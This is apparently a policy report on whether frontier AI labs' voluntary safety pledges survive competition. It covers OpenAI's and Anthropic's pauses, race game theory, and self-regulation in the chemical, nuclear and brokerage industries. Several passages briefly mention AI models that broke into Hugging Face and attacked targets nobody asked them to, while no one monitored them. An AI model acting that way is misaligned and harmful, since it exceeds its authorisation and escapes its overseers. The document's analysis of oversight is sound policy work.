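OpenAI's pause on Astra in August is the largest sacrifice any developer has made under its own framework. The pause halted part of the training and delayed a significant number of research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had set out both the condition and the response in its framework 16 months earlier.

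The timing makes it harder to tell whether a policy caused the pause. OpenAI announced it 17 days after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was under intense scrutiny and might have slowed down anyway. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, which does not rule out the incident as part of the reason.

The promise probably mattered, partly because other people could cite it. Thirteen days before the pause, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode had cited the Critical definition to Fortune and asked whether OpenAI would put the required safeguards in place before continuing. The written promise let critics ask why OpenAI was not doing what it had said it would do, rather than only say that it ought to be more careful. OpenAI's staff could presumably ask the same thing.

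This kind of pressure works only if the promise is specific. Nobody could have held Anthropic to a similar clause, because its policy rarely obliges it to stop. Yet Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco reported. Companies therefore sometimes pause releases even when no written promise requires it.

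## Whether commitments hold when competitors do not share them

A company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that carries on. In February 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single developer could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on their own later that year. Whether such restraint can last depends on what a company gains by releasing products while its rivals wait.

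### A game between two developers

Suppose two companies each have a new model that needs three more months of safety work. Each company has to choose whether to wait or ship now without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented scores for everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and its own share of any harm.

| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
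| Company ships | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to ship or wait. If its rival waits, a company earns 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If its rival ships, it earns 1 by shipping and nothing by waiting. Shipping is better in both cases, so both companies ship and earn 1, although both would have earned 3 if they had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge to wait does not solve it if breaking the pledge carries no penalty.

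A large enough penalty can remove the incentive to ship. Shipping is worth exactly 1 more than waiting, whatever the rival does, so the expected penalty (its size times the chance of detection) has to exceed 1. If outsiders catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty must exceed 4, which is the entire payoff to a company that ships while its rival waits.

Now suppose a lone shipper earns only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a model that its maker rushed out. A company that thinks its rival will wait with probability *q* expects 3*q* from waiting and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from shipping. Waiting is better whenever *q* is above one half. A public promise can therefore work without a fine, by making each company more confident that the other will wait. But if that confidence falls below one half, both companies ship, and neither would gain by waiting alone.

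Trust is harder to sustain in a bigger group. Suppose a company has five rivals, and an early release by any one of them is enough to ruin the benefit of waiting. The chance that all five wait must then be more than 50%. If they decide independently, each must be more than about 87% likely to wait, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about one half.

Companies also compete repeatedly. Suppose that in the first game, a rival would respond to one early release by shipping in every later round. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one in three. At a chance of one half, for example, a company that keeps waiting expects 6 points in total, and one that ships expects 5 (4 now and 1 from later rounds). This is encouraging for ordinary product launches, which come every few months. It is much less encouraging for a model that might give its owner a permanent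 lead, because the company might not expect another round.

### Which game the companies are playing

Filters against biological weapons look more like the second game. Anthropic says they are affordable, so a developer that skips them saves little and risks a scandal. That may be why the three leading developers all strengthened their protections in 2025, though no common rule required it.

Halting development looks more like the first game, especially when the model speeds up AI research. A company that continues can use the model to build a better one, and its lead may grow. Much of this happens inside the company, where rivals cannot see it.

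*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation easier, each corresponding to a number in the game: developers trust one another (*q*), gain from cooperating with each other (the 3), lose little by cooperating alone (the 0), gain little by defecting alone (the 4), and do badly when nobody cooperates (the 1). A common standard could improve several of these conditions at once. For instance, large customers might agree to buy only from developers that meet it, which would lower the reward for shipping early.

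Anthropic tries to change the same numbers through competition, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that takes precautions alone earns more than zero, because it attracts staff its rivals want.

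Amodei is not a neutral source on this effect, and he admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works best for a company at the front of the field, but being there also speeds the field up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that job candidates may name a safety practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about how much it matters. His main objection is that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". If so, drawing rivals into competing on both safety and capabilities does more harm than good.

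### Published models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) replaces the choice between waiting and shipping with a sliding scale of safety. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins the race. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, to 1, where it considers that as bad as a disaster.

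When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the range of skill divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity between them, up to 1. With a skill range of 1 and full enmity, two teams choose 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Four teams choose 1/4, and the chance rises to 75%. If the range of skill doubles, two teams choose complete safety, because cutting corners has less effect on who wins.

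The paper's most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the two teams know each other's skill. To stay ahead, the leader can then choose a safety level no higher than its lead, which averages 1/3. This is a problem for a common standard that would have companies publish comparable test scores, since they would also learn from the scores how close the race is. But the teams in the model learn about each other's skill, not their precautions. A standard that shows companies their rivals' precautions could have the opposite effect by building the trust that the second game depends on.

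*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines how the length of a race affects its outcome. In a short race, developers who ignore safety are bound to win, at a cost to society. In a long race, setbacks from carelessness have time to affect the result, and under some conditions more risk-taking would even benefit society. The paper concludes that regulating every developer in every situation might not have the intended effect. Both models leave out a great deal, including governments and staff who can resign in protest. The models are most useful for showing which facts matter, such as the number of serious competitors and how soon one might win.

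### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. But it said it might loosen its rules, in consultation with governments, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but relaxed several rules. Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because its teams had been testing so often that the quality of the tests suffered. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own became a "checkpoint" that prompted more tests, whereas it would previously have triggered stronger safeguards automatically.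 Anthropic also dropped a fixed safety buffer for its tests because the science could not support a precise figure.

At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had broken its own rules in small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

The same version widened the exception for competitors so that a reckless company could trigger it. The first policy had described something closer to a rogue state. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if any frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this put the world at serious risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

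In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is reasonable, but the change also removed a deadline the company was about to reach. Two months later, it released its first model with level 3 safeguards, and the promise would have required it to have finished tests for level 4 by then.

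Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that the world could become less safe if a careful company stopped alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The board approved the change unanimously.

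Anthropic also blamed federal policy, which had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The company had always expected the safeguards for its highest levels to be too hard for one company, and had hoped that governments would be coordinating them by the time it reached those levels. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

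It therefore separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and added an appendix on competitors with three scenarios:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
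- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every developer with a comparable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will delay until it matches their precautions.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could copy it for about the same cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

In the game, delaying makes sense in the first two scenarios. A company with a long lead has no rival close enough to exploit a delay, and a company whose rivals are all waiting can wait too. But most real races fall between these scenarios, with several developers close together and at least one careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, which is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. The duties also apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models able to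 compress two years of AI progress into one.

### The argument over version 3

Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the promise was firmer than it was. His point is fair for the versions from October 2024 onwards. The exception in the first policy was much narrower, and people who relied on that policy had some reason to feel misled.

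A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the case for continuing development. Suppose Anthropic thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. On those numbers, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely, because a more dangerous developer would take the lead. But every developer can believe that it is the safest. If all of them do, none will stop, even though at most one of them can be right.

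Anthropic also gave up the promise before it had to. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals overtook it, "has not yet arisen". It could have waited until a rival behaved that way and then used the exception it already had. The case for acting early is that a company should not wait until a crisis to say that it will not keep its word. A conditional promise may also be worth more than an unconditional one if people believe only the conditional one.

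### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at its High or Critical level without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

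Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. The company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer used them. It also warned that it might not adopt the framework itself unless others did the same.

| Policy | If the company knows little about its rivals | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
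| Anthropic, October 2024 | It keeps its required safeguards | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent protections |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Unclear | Other developers do not adopt similar rules |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It keeps its required safeguards | A confirmed release by a rival without comparable protections |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has no duty to delay | Clear evidence of a long lead, or strong evidence that all rivals are careful |

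OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place until it can show that a rival has behaved badly, while Anthropic must delay only once it can show that its rivals are behaving well or are far behind. This matters because companies know little about one another's precautions, so OpenAI should be bound by its commitment far more often than Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier exception worked much as OpenAI's does now.

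Even OpenAI's version could allow standards to fall. If safeguards were rated out of ten, five developers might be at 8 when a sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. If all five had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 4, provided it judged the extra risk small, because it would still be more protective than the sixth. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warn that this "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". A minimum standard could limit this decline if it applied regardless of what outsiders did.

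### Anthropic delays a training run

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that slowing down was now necessary, though it had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the models that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies bring in outside evaluators and give them roughly the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in evaluators.

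David Karpf, who studies politics and technology, was unimpressed. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. The game supports this point, since better detection achieves nothing when the penalty is zero, unless embarrassment deters companies as a fine would.

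On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay was separate from its pause on releasing new advanced models. Anthropic had decided that its alignment and its protection against theft were not yet good enough for the next generation. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI had explained its own slowdown by citing both the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about its Astra model.

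*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Each time a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to help develop later models. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait in a similar way, perhaps for 60 to 90 days.

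Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimates:

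| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

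The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei is measuring the delay against Anthropic's lead over its rivals and Lifland is measuring it against the arrival of dangerous AI. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use what its staff have learned since November. Lifland says the model probably underestimates the effect slightly, and the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain. The 60–90-day figures also assume, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Even so, if Anthropic continues the 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment, that wait could matter more than the widely reported six-week delay.

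Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished training one generation of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. The transfer of more than 100 people is harder to explain as routine, and may have been a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

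### Acting alone and acting together

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. In the first game, a company that waits alone gets nothing, so this suggests that the game overstates how much a short delay hurts a company. Investors may have valued the caution, or they may have concluded that a six-week delay would not hurt the business. They might react very differently to a six-month delay.

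The risk to Anthropic's reputation may have acted as a penalty. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei says the company chose the delay itself, but it had good reason to want to look careful that month.

The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals. They do not show that it could withstand a long delay. Amodei thinks a useful slowdown would be long, and he wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A year is more than 120 times the delay that the AI Futures Project attributes to Anthropic's six-week pause. No company has offered to accept a delay of close to a year on its own.

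Developers acting together could wait much longer, since none would fall behind the others. An agreement to delay is legally risky in the United States, as Amodei acknowledges, so it would probably need the government's support. He now wants the government to be able to block the release and internal use of a model that is too dangerous. Such a law would also provide the penalty that Karpf found missing.

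American companies would still have Chinese competitors. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. He would like a year or two, and hopes to extend the lead with export controls on chips. Lifland doubts that this will be enough, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have it resume research only if China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, since it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits.

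They disagree largely about how long the safety work will take. If it takes a year or two, a standard that covers American developers, combined with limits on China's access to chips, might provide most of the time needed. If it takes a decade, even a standard that every American company obeyed would not provide enough time unless China joined it.

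## What voluntary codes achieved in other industries

AI companies have made joint safety pledges only since 2023, so there is still little evidence about them. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have policed themselves for decades, long enough for researchers to check the results. Their efforts range from a widely admired system of nuclear inspections to a chemical industry code that may have made its members pollute more.

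### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of every chemical company, because most people did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main US trade association responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care and made all its members adopt it.

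The code contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Each company set its own targets, as AI developers do today. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members called its approach to members a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had not expelled anyone by 2000.

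*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, had reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. It used emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant against that figure.

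Companies that joined the code polluted more than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved no faster after the code began than before it, while non-members began improving faster. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

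The comparison is hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. If companies with old, dirty plants were keener to join, and such plants are harder to clean up, members would have improved slowly even if the code had helped them. King and Lenox adjusted for differences such as size, sector and how well known a company was. They also compared each company before and after it joined or left. The harmful effect was no longer statistically significant in that test, but few companies had joined or left, so there was little data.

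In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger isolated the effect of membership by using instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if political pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Changes in pollution at such plants should therefore show the effect of membership. For companies with a single plant, the researchers used other factors, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed.

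The study's final estimate, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of cuts. The exact figure is uncertain, since an earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found a 7–9% increase in air pollution per worker in some tests and no clear effect in others. The method would also give the wrong estimate if what a company learned at a plant in one state helped it reduce pollution at a plant in another. But neither research team found that the code reduced pollution on average.

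Joining a voluntary code could make a company behave worse if membership protects it from criticism. King and Lenox describe the code as a possible "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. After an accident, a member could point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two related dangers, adverse selection (the worst companies have the most reason to join) and moral hazard (members make less effort after joining).

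The code seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. It used pressure from pollution regulators as an instrument, because such pressure may persuade a company to join but should not directly affect accidents at a plant. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would have avoided losses of $180 million a year.

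One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion hurts a company's own workers and equipment, while pollution mostly hurts other people. If so, a voluntary AI code may work better for preventing the theft of model weights, which are among a developer's most valuable assets, than for reducing dangers that fall mainly on the public.

### What outside auditors changed

Critics of Responsible Care complained that nobody checked whether members followed it. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a 1992 test in which campaigners called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the code required companies to make public. Of those plants, 58% responded, and only 17% of the respondents answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated their test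 two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

From 2005, the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor. Many people now want a similar requirement for AI companies.

Two studies compared how members and non-members changed after 2005, so that anything affecting the whole industry, such as a recession, would largely cancel out. Both also corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

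The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified companies' management systems without requiring a particular level of emissions. A company could pass with good procedures and modest goals. The auditors in the 2026 accord would have much the same job. For accidents, there may also have been less room for improvement. A 2014 paper by Li and colleagues found that members no longer had a clear advantage after 1995, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

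Members did benefit from the programme. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that government safety inspectors made fewer planned visits to members' plants, and possibly more lenient ones. Members were about as likely as other companies to be inspected, but planned inspections were more stringent than other kinds. AI regulators could make the same mistake if they took membership of a standards body as evidence that a developer was safe.

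### The nuclear industry's inspectors

After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since, and it now has 22 members.

The institute explains its methods in *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. About every two years, a team visits each plant and compares it with standards that often go beyond the law. The teams include engineers and managers on loan from other plants, who know good practice from their own work. The institute expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025. It gives the company a written report and an overall score, then checks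 that the company fixes the problems.

If a company does not respond, the institute's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. The last step is suspension. The institute cannot fine anyone, but it also sends its reports to a mutual insurer that covers the operators, and a poor evaluation can raise a company's annual premiums.

The institute is backed by the NRC, which can shut a plant down. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that the institute has twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

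Nuclear operators also have strong reasons to care about one another's safety. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the fullest account of how the industry changed, describes their position well. A second serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also makes all operators contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance.

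The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill found that nuclear operators had greatly reduced emergency shutdowns over 30 years, and it gave the institute part of the credit (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

It is hard to say how large a part the nuclear institute played. Every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators make more money when their plants run reliably. The statistical evidence that the institute succeeded is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution.

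The institute has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. Lochbaum (2017) writes that only a thin layer of metal remained, and that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspections because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor. Neither the institute nor the NRC had stopped the corrosion, which had gone on for years.

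Some of the institute's practices would be easier for an AI body to copy than others. The institute keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly to inspectors. That is reasonable when an insurer reads the reports and a regulator carries out its own inspections, but without those checks, confidentiality would mostly protect the companies. The institute also does not lobby for nuclear power. According to Petroleum News, the Deepwater Horizon commission thought the oil industry's main trade association had compromised its role as a standard-setter by lobbying. The AI companies planning a Standards Authority would do well to keep it separate from their own lobbyists.

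It could take years for such a body to gain authority. According to slides on the website of CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged the institute during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more power. Its admirers also didn't think it could replace regulation. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that when the Deepwater Horizon commission considered a similar body for oil companies, its co-chairman said the body would have to add to strong federal rules, not replace them.

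### How FINRA gets its power

The three AI companies have based their plan on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. This private organisation oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, whose fees pay for most of its work.

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for its members, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of them. FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a company expelled from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, would have lost its membership of a trade association.

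Even with these powers, FINRA has missed major frauds. Its own 2009 review found that between 2003 and 2005 it had received warnings from at least five sources about certificates of deposit sold by the financier Allen Stanford. Staff doubted that the certificates fell within FINRA's remit, and Stanford kept selling them until 2009, in a fraud of about $7 billion. An AI body that covered only released models could fail in the same way if its staff heard about a dangerous internal model and decided it was outside their remit.

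FINRA has also had limited success in keeping bad brokers out. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers caught by their firms lost their jobs, but 44% of those found new ones in the industry within a year. The study doesn't show what would have happened without FINRA. It was also possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records.

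In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought that a private body probably could not expel a firm without government supervision.

The planned Standards Authority would have no such government backing. Stan reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and certify outside auditors, but that the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have. As it stands, it would be closer to Responsible Care after 2005 than to FINRA.

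### Other environmental programmes

Three industries are a small sample, and it would be easy to choose three that support a particular conclusion. Li and colleagues (2014) survey research on a wider range of voluntary programmes, most of them American and environmental. Seven of the studies they cite found that a programme improved its members' performance, and six found no improvement or a decline.

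In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. Four studies concluded that this 33/50 programme worked, and three concluded that it did not. A study of Sustainable Slopes, a programme for ski resorts, found no evidence that members did better than other resorts.

The results are more encouraging for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that uses outside auditors. Two studies found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. This is surprising because similar audits under Responsible Care did not work. One possible explanation is that companies usually choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, so those that do may already be keen to improve, and the studies may not have fully corrected for that. The chemical association, by contrast, required all its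 members to obtain certification, including the reluctant ones.

Voluntary programmes sometimes work, but a government that relied on one without checking the results would be taking a considerable risk.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for success

Andrew King, who carried out the first Responsible Care study with Lenox, later described three features of effective programmes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Such programmes discipline members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, judge compliance impartially, often with outside help, and give members a forum for changing the rules. The accord's regular meetings could provide that forum. The nuclear case suggests that an effective programme also needs a small group of members who suffer from one another's failures.

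| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | FINRA | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Little | Yes, with staff from other operators | Yes | Promised in the accord, with no set depth |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, not used | Higher premiums, suspension, referral to the regulator | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None in the joint pledges |
| Credible threat of law | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong in Europe, unpredictable in the United States |
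| Few members who suffer from one another's failures | Partly, with about 160 members | Yes | No | Few leading developers, but they are rivals |

AI companies have started to allow outside inspection, but they could not easily copy the nuclear industry's method of having engineers from one plant inspect another. Most electricity companies served separate regions when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so a visiting engineer usually did not work for a competitor. OpenAI would have much better reasons to keep Google's engineers away from its unreleased models. An AI body would therefore need expert inspectors who did not work for a rival, and those are scarce.

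Frontier AI falls furthest short on sanctions. The companies could copy the link between audits and insurance without waiting for Congress, by forming a mutual insurer that charges more to developers with poor audits. But premiums affect behaviour only if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. The courts have barely begun to decide when an AI developer is liable, so an insurer would not yet know how much to charge.

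**A credible threat of law.** The European Commission can impose large fines, and the White House showed in June that it could make Anthropic withdraw its best models. American developers therefore have reason to fear government action, but they can't be sure what would trigger it. Nuclear operators know what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires, and the commission has its own inspectors to follow up a warning, but no American agency has that role for AI.

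Nuclear operators are few and suffer from one another's failures. The leading AI developers are also few, but their interests are less well aligned. If one company has an accident, its customers can switch to another, so a moderate accident at OpenAI could be good for Anthropic's business. Only a disaster bad enough to lead to new rules for every developer would clearly hurt them all. A law that made every large developer contribute to the damages from an accident at any of them, as nuclear operators must, would give them a stronger reason to police one another. Such a law would be much harder to apply to Chinese developers, whose models American customers can download.

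Outsiders would need better data than they have now to tell whether even a well-designed AI code was working. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care was not working, but they could show this only because federal law had made chemical plants report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They warn that in many industries such a study "would be almost impossible". AI is still one of those industries. The nearest equivalent to emissions reporting would be a requirement to report every serious incident, and California defines incidents so narrowly that its rules fall well short of that.

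## Who would check compliance, and which developers would be covered

Inspectors from a single institute visit every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, but no inspectors have that kind of access to frontier AI developers. Six American companies agreed in the 2026 accord to hire outside auditors, but the accord does not define what makes an auditor independent. No Chinese developer has signed it, and several publish models that anyone can download and run.

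### What an auditor would need

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company has followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough to contain the danger. After the Hugging Face break-in, a compliance reviewer would have checked whether OpenAI was running the safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.6 Sol. An adequacy reviewer would also have asked why that requirement might not apply during tests. As long as companies write their own frameworks, an auditor who checks only compliance will pass a company that follows a weak one.

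Either kind of reviewer needs evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four types:

- documents about how the company is meant to work, such as its published policies and organisation chart;
- internal reports and system documentation, which show how it puts the policies into practice;
- staff interviews and outside inquiries, which show whether people follow the procedures;
- technical evidence, such as code and monitoring systems.

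The simplest review they describe covers only a company's policies and organisation charts. At OpenAI in June 2026, such a review would have found a framework with rules on misalignment and a committee to apply them. The reviewer would have needed to talk to staff or look at the monitoring systems to learn that nobody was watching the model that later attacked Hugging Face.

An audit also needs to cover the whole company, because a model can do damage before it becomes a product. Findings go out of date quickly, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to a model.

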